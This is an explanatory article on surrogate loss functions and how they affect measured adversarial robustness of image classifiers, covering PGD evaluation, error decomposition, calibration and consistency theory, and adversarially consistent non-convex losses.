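# Surrogate losses and measured robustness: how optimising a proxy can misstate how robust a model is

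## What are surrogate losses, and what does a robustness score measure?

A surrogate loss is a function that engineers optimise in place of the quantity they care about, because that quantity is hard to optimise directly. In classification, the quantity is the error rate, and the usual surrogate is a smooth function called cross-entropy. Testers also use surrogate losses to measure adversarial robustness, which is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its inputs slightly to fool it. The loss, often the same one used to train the model, guides a search for alterations that cause mistakes. The robustness score is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the search.

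RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robustness scores. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 models on the leaderboard's largest track, which uses CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and lets the tester change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The most robust model correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% after AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The averages across all 98 models are 87.49% and 53.44%. Accuracy under attack depends on the attacks as well as the model, and separating their effects requires some definitions.

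### From logits to losses

A classifier takes an input, here an image, and gives every class a raw score called a logit. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. If a picture of a cat gets 2.0 for cat, 1.5 for dog and −1.0 for ship, the margin is 0.5 and the prediction is right. A negative margin means the prediction is wrong. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) also counts a tie, where the margin is zero, as an error.

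The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and its average over a set of examples is the error rate. Cross-entropy loss is computed from probabilities, which the softmax function produces by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that they sum to 1. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. For the cat picture, that probability is 0.60 and the loss is 0.50. Hinge loss is 1 minus the margin, or zero once the margin exceeds 1.

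With only two classes all three losses depend on the margin alone, and cross-entropy at margin $m$ becomes $\ln(1+e^{-m})$:

| Margin | Probability of correct class | 0-1 loss | Cross-entropy | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| −0.1 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.74 | 1.1 |
| −3.0 | 0.05 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.0 |

When the margin falls from 0.1 to −0.1, the 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 while cross-entropy barely changes. Cross-entropy grows about thirteenfold as the margin falls from 3.0 to 0.1, although the 0-1 loss stays at 0 throughout. Hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so a small hinge loss guarantees a small error rate, as Grosse explains in the course notes *Lecture 1, Part 3*. Cross-entropy in natural logarithms is not quite an upper bound on the 0-1 loss (0.74 against 1 in the fourth row), but dividing it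 by ln 2, about 0.69, makes it one without changing which model minimises it.

### Why engineers do not train on the error rate

Most training uses gradient descent. For each weight, the algorithm computes how much a tiny change would affect the loss, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. With the 0-1 loss, a tiny change to a weight almost never changes a prediction, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't move. The exception is when an example sits exactly on the boundary between two classes, where the loss jumps and has no gradient.

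Smoothness alone does not make a good surrogate. Squared error, the squared distance between the predicted probability and the right answer, is smooth, but when a model trains on it, the worst mistakes have hardly any effect. In Grosse's example of a confident mistake, the model gives the correct class a probability of only 0.0067. The slope of the squared error with respect to the model's raw score is then about −0.0066, while the slope of cross-entropy is −0.993, some 150 times as steep.

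Replacing gradient descent with a better algorithm would not make the 0-1 loss practical to minimise in general. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, proved this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Their result covers datasets on which a simple rule, an "and" of yes-or-no features, is right 99% of the time. A linear classifier can express that rule, so some linear classifier is also right 99% of the time. But finding any linear classifier that is right on even 51% of the examples is NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm can do it on every such dataset unless P = NP. Always predicting the more common label is already right on at least 50% of the examples.

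The theorem concerns worst-case datasets, which real image collections may not resemble. It also covers only algorithms that must return a linear classifier. For algorithms that can return any kind of predictor, the argument for hardness relies on cryptographic and average-case assumptions instead of NP-hardness, according to *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015). Still, nobody has a general method for minimising the error rate directly, so practitioners use surrogates such as cross-entropy and hinge loss. For a linear model, both losses are convex (bowl-shaped), so gradient descent reaches the minimum. For a deep network, they have many local minima. Even when the minimum of a convex surrogate can be found, the linear classifier it selects is not necessarily the one with the fewest errors, as *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization*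 (2015) notes. Whether minimising the surrogate also minimises the error rate is the question of consistency, which has its own theory.

### The worst case, and how testers search for it

Risk is the expected loss on an input from the population that the model will face. An average over held-out test examples estimates it without bias. Robustness asks about the worst case around each input, so the tester first fixes a threat set, the changes that the test permits. "Each pixel value by at most 8/255" is the usual one for CIFAR-10, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then define what has come to be called adversarial risk:

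$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $S$ the threat set and $\delta$ one permitted change. When $L$ is the 0-1 loss, the inner maximum is 1 if any permitted change causes an error and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is 1 minus this risk. The definition assumes that the threat set is small enough that no permitted change alters the true label, a condition that *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) makes explicit.

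Checking every permitted change is out of the question. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and if each can take up to 17 settings the number of permitted versions runs to some 3,780 digits. Testers search instead, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name it climbs, since descending on the negative of a loss means ascending on the loss:

1. Add random noise to the image, staying inside the threat set.
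2. Compute the gradient of the chosen loss with respect to the pixels, which tells for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by one fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, ignoring the size of the gradient and keeping only its sign.
4. Wherever a value has strayed too far from the original, bring it back to the nearest permitted value (the "projection").
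5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times, then see what the model predicts.

Each round computes $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection. Testers can also restart the procedure from new random noise and keep the worst outcome.

The score depends on both the number of steps and the number of restarts. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images altered with seven PGD steps of size 2, which is called adversarial training. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method (a single large step), 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty. Lengthening the search from one step to twenty thus lowered the same network's measured robust accuracy by about ten points. On MNIST, a set of handwritten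 digits, another of their networks scored 93.2% against forty steps from one random start and 89.3% against a hundred steps from twenty random starts.

### One loss, two opposite jobs

Training changes the model to lower the surrogate loss on fixed examples, whereas a robustness test keeps the model fixed and changes the input to raise that loss. Adversarial training combines the two by adjusting the model to minimise the loss on inputs chosen to maximise it, and the standard recipe uses cross-entropy for both steps.

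Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the property that justifies using a surrogate loss to train a model doesn't justify using it to attack one. Engineers train with losses that are upper bounds on the 0-1 loss, so a low surrogate loss guarantees a low error. A high surrogate loss doesn't guarantee any errors. For example, an attack that reduces an image's margin from 3.0 to 0.1 multiplies the cross-entropy by thirteen, but the model still classifies the image correctly. A tester would want a lower bound on the error, because raising it far enough does guarantee mistakes, and cross-entropy is not a lower bound. This argument doesn't establish how often cross-entropy attacks fail in practice.

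### From the true risk to the reported figure

Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, lay out everything that stands between the risk one would like to know and the number that ends up in a paper. They describe a chain of four risks. All four count errors with the 0-1 loss, and they differ in which altered input they look at:

| Risk | Permitted changes | Altered input that counts |
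|---|---|---|
| R1 | Any that leave the image looking the same to a person | The worst one for the 0-1 loss |
| R2 | The threat set | The worst one for the 0-1 loss |
| R3 | The threat set | The one that maximises the surrogate loss |
| R4 | The threat set | The one that the attack returns |

Each step down the table makes the computation easier and adds an error. E1 (R1 − R2) comes from the threat set, E2 (R2 − R3) from the surrogate loss, and E3 (R3 − R4) from imperfect search. In an invented example, suppose that 60 images in 100 have an indistinguishable version that the model misclassifies (R1), and that 50 of them have such a version within 8/255 (R2). The model misclassifies the exact maximiser of cross-entropy for 45 images (R3) and the version PGD returns for 40 (R4). Then E1 is 10 points, E2 and E3 are 5 each, and the paper reports a robust accuracy of 60% for a model whose true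 figure is 40%.

E1 is positive so long as the threat set contains only changes that a person would overlook. No choice of loss or attack can reduce it, so a leaderboard that fixes its threat set in advance can at best estimate R2. Xia and colleagues think E1 may be the hardest of the errors to deal with, because a real attacker has no reason to respect the tester's limits. They suspect that the right loss can eliminate E2. With two classes, E2 is already zero for cross-entropy, which falls steadily as the margin rises, so the input with the highest loss also has the lowest margin. With three or more classes, cross-entropy also depends on the other logits, and the input with the highest loss may not have the lowest margin.

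Mądry and colleagues offer some reassurance about E3. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that PGD comes close to the highest cross-entropy that gradient methods can reach, though they concede that isolated higher peaks may exist. The result bears only on E3, because a search can maximise cross-entropy very well and still end at a correctly classified image. It is also limited to the networks they examined. In other networks, E3 can be very large because of gradient masking, where the gradients no longer lead to errors that exist.

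Xia and colleagues also tried to measure the pieces. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with cross-entropy PGD and measured a robust accuracy of 62.3%. Adding images crafted against four other models lowered it to 61.9%. When they repeated both steps with 22 losses instead of one, and counted an image as robust only if every attack on it failed, the figure fell to 56.5%. Four other defences lost between five and six points at the same stage. Xia and colleagues read the drop as evidence of E2, which is probably partly right, but the extra losses also raised the number of attacks per image from 5 to 110, so some of the drop may come from searching more.

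Then they widened the threat set to include changes with a limit on their total size across the image, and accuracy fell to 3.5%. Most of that drop is E1. The size of E1 depends on accepting that the new changes really are imperceptible, and the evidence for that is a few sample pictures. The network had also been trained only against the original threat set.

### Why a failed search flatters the model

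Uesato and colleagues had earlier defined a model's obscurity to an attack as its true adversarial risk minus the risk that the attack finds. With the 0-1 loss, this is the difference between R2 and R4, which equals E2 + E3. Nobody can compute obscurity exactly because the true risk is unknown, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound. If a second attack finds a higher risk than the first, the model's obscurity to the first is at least the difference between the two risks.

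Uesato and colleagues examined a defence that passes each image through a trained denoiser before classifying it. The defence had won a competition against attackers who could not see inside it. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with pixel changes of at most 2 on the 255 scale, it scored 75% against images crafted to fool the undefended classifier. When the researchers ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, accuracy fell to 0%. The defence's obscurity to the original attack was therefore 75 points, its entire original score.

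The result was different for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which scored 47% against PGD. A search that uses no gradients beat PGD on only 0.2% of the images. This is some evidence that the 47% score is accurate, although two searches can miss the same errors.

On the images tested, the error can only make a model look more robust than it is. When an attack returns a misclassified image, running the model on that image confirms the mistake. When it returns nothing, there may be no mistake to find or the search may have been too weak, and the score counts both cases as robust. E3 alone can be negative, because a search that stops short of the highest surrogate loss may find a misclassified image even when the image with the highest surrogate loss is classified correctly. But every error an attack finds inside the threat set is already counted in R2, so R4 can never exceed R2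 and E2 + E3 can never be negative. Ordinary test accuracy, by contrast, can be too high or too low by chance. AutoAttack's 75.28% is therefore an upper bound on the leading model's robust accuracy on the tested images, and further attacks can only lower that bound or leave it unchanged.

Occasionally a score is obviously too high to be true. Mądry and colleagues cite a defence by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban with a reported accuracy of 70% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.7, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Such an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell them apart. The evaluation had used only the single-step attack.

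## When does lowering a surrogate loss lower the error rate?

Training lowers the surrogate loss, and the engineer expects the error rate to fall as well. For two-class problems with unaltered inputs, there is a precise theory of when it does.

With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a model needs only one score per input, the logit for +1 minus the logit for −1. The model predicts +1 when the score is positive, and the margin is the score multiplied by the true label. When labels are noisy, identical inputs can have different labels, so even the best possible rule makes some errors. If $\eta$ is the probability that an input has the label +1, the best rule predicts +1 wherever $\eta$ is above one half. The error rate of this rule is the Bayes error.

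### Calibration and consistency

Take a single input with $\eta = 0.7$. A score of $s$ gives a margin of $s$ with probability 0.7 and $-s$ with probability 0.3, so the expected value of a surrogate loss $\phi$ is

$$C_\eta(s) = \eta\,\phi(s) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-s).$$

Expected hinge loss is lowest at $s = 1$. Expected logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with two classes, is lowest at $s = \ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. Both scores are positive, so minimising either loss gives the right prediction.

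Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call a loss calibrated if, for every $\eta$ other than one half, the lowest expected loss among scores that are zero or have the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest among all scores. Consistency, the corresponding property for a whole population of inputs, requires that, for every data distribution, any sequence of models whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum also has an error rate that approaches the Bayes error. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the two properties are equivalent for losses that depend only on the two-class margin.

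They also found that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at a margin of zero and its slope there is negative. The slope of $C_\eta$ at $s=0$ is $(2\eta-1)\phi'(0)$. If $\eta$ is above one half and $\phi'(0)$ is negative, $C_\eta$ falls as the score becomes positive, and by convexity no negative score gives a lower value of $C_\eta$ than a score of zero. Hinge loss passes this test because its kink is at a margin of 1, so it is still differentiable at zero, with a negative slope.

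If a convex surrogate loss has a kink at zero, minimising it can fail to minimise the error rate. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to $e^{-2m}$ for margins $m$ up to zero and $e^{-m}$ above, which is convex and always decreasing. At an input with $\eta = 0.6$, the expected loss is lowest at $s=0$. If a sequence of models has scores that approach zero from below, its expected loss approaches the minimum, but every model predicts the less likely class and has an error rate of 60% at that input, where 40% was possible.

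With more than two classes, even minimising hinge loss can fail to minimise the error rate. For an input whose three classes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, hinge loss on the multi-class margin has an expected value of 1 when the logits are equal. Raising the first logit by $t$, for $t$ up to 1, gives $0.4(1-t) + 0.6(1+t) = 1 + 0.2t$, so a tie has a lower expected loss than the correct prediction. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, attribute the negative result for this loss to Zhang (2004), who also showed that cross-entropy remains consistent for any number of classes.

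### How much error can a small excess loss hide?

Consistency describes a limit that no training run reaches, so Bartlett and colleagues also bounded the excess error (the error rate minus the Bayes error) in terms of the excess surrogate risk (the surrogate risk minus its lowest possible value). For a convex, calibrated loss, the derivation takes three steps.

1. At an input where the model predicts the less likely class, its chance of error is higher than the best rule's by $\theta = |2\eta - 1|$. At every other input the excess error is zero.
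2. A score with the wrong sign has an expected loss of at least $\phi(0)$. The best score has an expected loss of $H(\eta) = \min_s C_\eta(s)$. The model's excess surrogate loss at that input is therefore at least $\psi(\theta) = \phi(0) - H\big(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\big)$.
3. The function $\psi$ is convex and equals zero at zero, so by Jensen's inequality its value at the average excess error is no higher than its average value over all inputs.

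Writing $R$ for the error rate, $R_\phi$ for the surrogate risk and stars for their lowest possible values, the result is

$$\psi\big(R(f) - R^*\big) \;\le\; R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*.$$

For hinge loss, $\phi(0) = 1$ and $H(\eta)$ is twice the smaller of $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, so $\psi(\theta) = \theta$. For logistic loss, $H(\eta)$ is the entropy of the label, and $\psi(\theta)$ is close to $\theta^2/2$ when $\theta$ is small. Solving for the excess error gives the following limits:

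| Loss | $\psi(\theta)$ | Excess error allowed by an excess loss of 0.005 | Allowed by 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\theta$ | 0.5 points | 0.005 points |
| Squared hinge | $\theta^2$ | 7.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Exponential | $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ | 10 points | 1 point |
| Logistic | about $\theta^2/2$ | 10 points | 1 point |

Because the losses have different scales, the change between columns matters more than the values in any one column. Cutting the excess loss a hundredfold cuts the upper bound on excess error a hundredfold for hinge loss, but only tenfold for the other three.

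The ten points of excess error for logistic loss can occur. Suppose that every input has a 55% chance of the label +1. The lowest possible logistic loss is 0.688, and a model that scores every input slightly below zero has a loss of 0.693. Its loss is only 0.005 above the minimum, but it predicts −1 everywhere and errs on 55% of inputs, when the lowest possible error rate is 45%. Bartlett and colleagues proved that such cases exist for any loss and any size of excess error, so no tighter bound can hold for all distributions.

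The square root comes from curvature. When $\eta$ is just above one half, $C_\eta$ slopes downwards from $s=0$ with a steepness proportional to $\theta$. Under hinge loss it keeps falling linearly until $s=1$, so the total drop is proportional to $\theta$. Under logistic loss it flattens out at about $s=2\theta$, so the initial slope and the distance are both proportional to $\theta$, and the drop is proportional to $\theta^2$. Mao and colleagues proved that every convex, twice continuously differentiable margin loss with a negative slope and positive curvature at zero has this square-root rate, and they extended the result to multi-class cross-entropy.

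A smooth loss can avoid the square root if it has no curvature near zero. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, build convex losses that are straight lines for margins between −1 and 1, joined to smooth tails. The resulting bound is linear, like that of hinge loss, but the gradient has no jumps. Mohri and Zhong report 2.6% higher accuracy than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with deliberately corrupted labels. A linear bound ought to help most with such labels, so the result doesn't establish an advantage on clean ones.

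On cleaner data, logistic loss has a much better guarantee than the table suggests. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives a linear bound for distributions where $\eta$ always stays some distance from one half. If each input's more likely label has a probability of at least 90%, an excess logistic loss of 0.005 allows at most 1.4 points of excess error, or 0.7 if the labels contain no noise. Most photographs of cats and ships are probably closer to these cases than to the 55% example, so image classifiers may seldom approach the ten-point worst case. Frank's main subject is adversarially altered inputs, for which no convex loss is consistent on every distribution.

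Even a tight bound is hard to apply to a loss curve, because the curve shows $R_\phi(f)$ and the bound is on the excess, $R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*$. The two are equal only when the labels are noise-free. In the 55% example, nearly all of the 0.693 loss is unavoidable, but an engineer who doesn't know how noisy the labels are can't tell.

### When the model cannot represent the best rule

The stars in the bound mark the lowest risk achievable by any measurable function, which in practice means any function at all. Bartlett and colleagues chose this comparison to separate the error due to the surrogate from the errors due to limited data and a limited model. A real model belongs to a restricted class, so the lowest surrogate risk it can reach may be far above $R_\phi^*$.

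Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, show how badly this can turn out for linear classifiers. Their example needs only four points on a line. With a 10% share of awkward examples and a distance of 0.01, it looks like this:

| Position | Label | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 5% |
| −0.01 | −1 | 45% |
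| 0.01 | +1 | 45% |
| 1 | −1 | 5% |

The best linear rule predicts +1 to the right of zero and errs on the 10% of examples at the two far points. But a linear score grows in magnitude with distance from zero, so this rule's scores are largest in magnitude at the points it misclassifies. The reversed rule classifies the far points correctly by a large margin and misclassifies the near points by a small one. With a score of $-3x$, its average logistic loss is 0.64, whereas every linear score with a positive slope has a loss above 0.69. Minimising the loss therefore selects a classifier that errs on 90% of the data. Ben-David and colleagues show that, for any convex loss, moving the near points closer to zero and making the far points rarer can push the selected classifier's error arbitrarily close to 100% and the best linear rule's error arbitrarily close to zero.

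This is consistent with the earlier theorem. An unrestricted function could label all four points correctly with a logistic loss near zero, so the reversed rule's full loss of 0.64 counts as excess. For an excess loss that large, the bound allows an excess error of 98 percentage points, so it holds but has no practical use here.

The example depends on most of the data lying very close to the boundary. Ben-David and colleagues also prove a guarantee for data that lie farther from it. Suppose that all inputs lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and that some linear rule classifies all but a share $\nu$ of them correctly and at a distance of at least $M$ from its boundary. Then the minimiser of hinge loss misclassifies at most a share $\nu(1 + 1/M)$ of the inputs. With $\nu$ at 1% and $M$ at 0.1, this bound is 11%. No convex loss can have a worst-case error rate below half the bound,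 so hinge loss is within a factor of two of the best convex loss. Logistic loss behaves similarly as $M$ shrinks, while the worst case grows with $1/M^2$ for squared hinge loss and exponentially in $1/M$ for exponential loss.

According to *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025), Long and Servedio found in 2013 that some inconsistent losses perform significantly better than a consistent one when the models are restricted to a suitable class. Their work prompted a search for guarantees that account for the class of models, usually written $\mathcal{H}$.

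### Bounds for a given class of models

An $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound compares a model $h$ with the best members of its own class:

$$R(h) - R^*_{\mathcal{H}} + M_{0\text{-}1}(\mathcal{H}) \;\le\; \Gamma\Big(R_\phi(h) - R^*_{\phi,\mathcal{H}} + M_\phi(\mathcal{H})\Big).$$

Here $R^*_{\mathcal{H}}$ and $R^*_{\phi,\mathcal{H}}$ are the lowest error rate and the lowest surrogate risk in the class, and $\Gamma$ is an increasing function that plays the role of the inverse of $\psi$. The two $M$ terms are minimisability gaps. Each gap is the lowest risk that a single model in the class can reach on all inputs together, minus the average over inputs of the lowest expected loss that can be reached when a model is chosen separately for each input. It measures the extra loss from having to use the same parameters for every input.

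For each point in the four-point example, some linear function has a logistic loss near zero at that point, but the best linear function across all four has a loss of 0.64. The minimisability gap for logistic loss is therefore 0.64. Even if training reduces the within-class excess $R_\phi(h) - R^*_{\phi,\mathcal{H}}$ to zero, $\Gamma(0.64)$ remains on the right-hand side of the bound. Here the bound gives the linear classifier no better guarantee than the older one, but it does show that the problem is a mismatch between the class and the data, which further training on the same loss cannot fix.

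The $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound improves on the older bound when a model class can produce only a limited range of scores. Suppose that a model can assign each input any score between −1 and 1 and that the labels contain no noise. The minimiser of logistic loss then scores every input 1 or −1, with the correct sign, so it makes no errors. Its loss is still 0.31 because the scores cannot go beyond that range. The older bound treats the whole 0.31 as excess and allows an error rate of up to 75%. The $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound correctly gives an error rate of zero, because the within-class excess and the minimisability gap are both zero.

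Mao and colleagues note that the gaps are zero when the class contains all measurable functions, and also in "realisable" cases, where some model in the class fits the population perfectly. They consider the realisable case particularly relevant to large neural networks. That is plausible for clean image data, since large networks can represent very complicated functions, but fitting every training image doesn't show that a network's gap on the population is zero. Mao and colleagues say that outside these situations, minimising the surrogate over a class cannot, in general, guarantee the lowest error rate in that class.

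### Comparing two imperfect models

Engineers often use a loss to choose between two trained models, neither of which is at the minimum. Consistency does not guarantee that the model with the lower loss makes fewer errors. Suppose that model A has a margin of 3.0 on 90 images and −0.1 on the other 10, while model B has a margin of 0.1 on all 100. A's average logistic loss is 0.12 and B's is 0.64, but A makes ten errors and B makes none. Both results satisfy the excess-risk bound, which only sets an upper limit on the number of errors.

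No surrogate useful for gradient descent avoids this problem entirely. Le and colleagues proved that a loss ranks every pair of models by error rate on every dataset only if it is a positive multiple of the 0-1 loss plus a constant that may depend on the label. Such a loss has the same value for all correctly classified examples with the same label. Cross-entropy and hinge loss fail this condition, since each is lower at a margin of 0.5 than at 0.1. The same condition applies when comparing worst-case risks.

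## Does that guarantee hold when inputs can be altered by an adversary?

The guarantee fails on some distributions for convex losses such as cross-entropy and hinge loss. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex loss of the margin is consistent when an adversary can move each input by up to $\varepsilon$.

The setting is again two classes and one score $f(x)$ per input. The threat set is every $x'$ at most $\varepsilon$ from the input $x$, and the theory assumes that the adversary always finds the worst one. The guarantee can fail here, because the average worst-case loss can be arbitrarily close to its minimum while the adversarial error stays far from its own.

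### A near-minimal loss with every input wrong

Frank gives a counterexample in which the two classes are equally common and both are spread uniformly over a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. An input's position gives no information about its label, so no classifier can have an adversarial error below 50%, and always predicting +1 achieves 50%. The counterexample then uses a model that gives the score $1/n$ everywhere except at the exact centre of the ball, where it gives $-1/n$.

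1. Every input in the ball lies within $\varepsilon$ of the centre. The adversary can therefore move any input labelled +1 to the centre, where the model predicts −1.
2. An input labelled −1 is already wrong where it stands, since the score there is positive. (If it happens to be at the centre, the adversary nudges it away.)
3. The adversarial error is therefore 100%, and the worst-case margin is $-1/n$ for every input.

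With logistic loss, the figures compare as follows with those of a model that gives the score $1/n$ everywhere, the centre included:

| $n$ | Worst-case loss, dip at the centre | Adversarial error | Worst-case loss, constant score | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3133 | 100% | 0.8133 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.7444 | 100% | 0.6944 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.6982 | 100% | 0.6932 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.6936 | 100% | 0.6931 | 50% |

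The lowest possible loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.6931, because convexity keeps the average of $\phi(s)$ and $\phi(-s)$ from falling below $\phi(0)$, and the adversary can only raise that average. The loss of the model with the dip tends to this minimum while its error stays 50 points above the best achievable, so no bound of the kind that Bartlett and colleagues proved can hold here.

Without the adversary, the dip does no harm. The centre is a single point with probability zero, and every model has an error of 50% on these data. Where the labels split evenly, either prediction is wrong half the time, so the sign of the score doesn't affect the ordinary error. With an adversary, the sign matters because if it changes anywhere within reach, the adversary can make the model wrong whichever label is correct. For evenly split labels, a convex loss is lowest when the score is zero, which is where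 the sign changes most easily.

The model doesn't have to be discontinuous, since a continuous one with a narrow dip at the centre has the same adversarial error. The labels don't have to be noisy either. Suppose the data consist of one picture of a ship and one of a cat, less than $2\varepsilon$ apart and always correctly labelled. The adversary can move either picture to the midpoint. Whatever score $s$ the model gives there, the average worst-case loss is at least the average of $\phi(s)$ and $\phi(-s)$, which is again at least $\ln 2$. If a model gives the score $-1/n$ at the midpoint and $1/n$ everywhere else, its loss approaches this minimum as $n$ grows, but it gets both pictures wrong, while a constant prediction would get one right.

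### Losses that make indecision expensive

The counterexample works because a score near zero is cheap. Meunier and colleagues showed that, for a continuous loss, adversarial calibration requires a score of zero to cost more than some other score when the labels split evenly. Frank and Niles-Weed later proved that this is the exact condition for adversarial consistency, for continuous losses that never increase with the margin and tend to zero, according to Frank. In symbols, the lowest value of $\tfrac12\phi(s) + \tfrac12\phi(-s)$ must be below $\phi(0)$. No convex loss can meet this condition, but some non-convex losses do:

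| Loss at margin $m$ | Expected loss at score 0, labels split evenly | At score 5 | Adversarially consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ | 0.69 | 2.51 | No |
| Hinge, $\max(0, 1-m)$ | 1 | 3 | No |
| Sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{m})$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Shifted sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{m-1})$ | 0.73 | 0.51 | Yes |
| ρ-margin with ρ = 1, $\min(1, \max(0, 1-m))$ | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

Under the ρ-margin loss, the model with the dip has a worst-case loss of 1 for every $n$, while a constant score of 1 has a loss of 0.5, so minimising the loss now rules out the bad model. Giving up convexity is not always enough, however. With the plain sigmoid, every score has the same average loss when labels are evenly split, so the loss does not discourage scores near zero. Meunier and colleagues fixed this by shifting the curve sideways. They proved that the shifted loss is calibrated but could not complete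 a proof of consistency.

These losses are harder to train with. The ρ-margin loss is flat for all negative margins, so a misclassified input contributes no gradient, as with the 0-1 loss. The shifted sigmoid in the table has a slope everywhere, but at a margin of −5 it is about 0.0025, compared with 0.993 for logistic loss. The consistency guarantee applies to a model that nearly minimises the loss, and gradient descent may never find one.

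### Which data cause the trouble

Frank calls the ball example atypical, and she had shown in an earlier paper how to identify such cases. Her result applies to absolutely continuous data, meaning that any set of zero volume, such as a single point, has zero probability. For such data, a convex loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense is also adversarially consistent exactly when the optimal robust classifier is "unique up to degeneracy", meaning that all optimal classifiers are equivalent. Two optimal classifiers are equivalent if every classifier that agrees with both wherever they agree is also optimal. In the ball example, "always +1" and "always −1" are both optimal but disagree everywhere, so they would be equivalent only if every classifier were optimal. Uniqueness therefore fails, because the classifier that predicts −1 only at the centre has an error of 100%.

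Whether convex losses are consistent can depend on how far the adversary can move inputs. Suppose the −1 class is normally distributed around −1 and the +1 class around 1, both with a standard deviation of 2 and equally common. The adversary's best attack shifts each class towards the other by $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the centres move to −0.5 and 0.5, and the lowest achievable adversarial error is 40.1%, up from 30.9% without an adversary. The shifted classes are equally likely only at zero, so the optimal classifier is unique and convex losses are consistent. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the shifted classes coincide, the lowest adversarial error is 50%, and convex losses are no longer consistent.

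Image tests usually assume that no permitted change alters the true label, which is a much more favourable case. If that holds exactly and every image has one correct label, the rule that always gives the correct label has zero adversarial error. Meunier and colleagues proved that every margin loss that is calibrated without an adversary is then also consistent when there is one. A well-chosen threat set therefore excludes the counterexample, at least with two classes and a model that can represent any function. Real datasets contain some ambiguous images, and real networks cannot represent every function. Still, this inconsistency is more likely to matter for noisy, overlapping classes than for distinct ones, such as cats and ships, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

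### How fast the adversarial error falls

Consistency alone gives no rate, so Frank derived bounds on the excess adversarial error. In the simplest case, where some classifier has an adversarial error of zero, any classifier's adversarial error is at most its adversarial surrogate risk divided by $\phi(0)$, which is the same bound as without an adversary. For example, an adversarial logistic loss of 0.005 means an adversarial error of at most about 0.7%.

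When the labels are noisy, the bound depends on how noisy they remain after the strongest attack. Suppose that, at every attacked input, the more likely label has a probability of at least $\tfrac12 + \alpha$. For logistic loss,

$$\text{excess adversarial error} \;\le\; \frac{2.62}{\ln 2 - H(\tfrac12 + \alpha)} \times \text{excess adversarial loss},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the label, as before, and 2.62 is a rounding of $(3+\sqrt5)/2$. At a probability of 90%, an excess loss of 0.005 allows 3.6 points of excess error, compared with 1.4 without an adversary. At 75% it allows 10 points. At 55% the limit is above 100%, so it excludes nothing. Some of this may be slack in the proof, since Frank notes that the constant can be improved for the ρ-margin loss and leaves open whether any of the bounds are optimal.

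The condition concerns the attacked data, which nobody observes. Labels can be reliable before the attack and evenly split after it, as in the cat-and-ship example. Frank says it is an open question which properties of the original data would prevent this.

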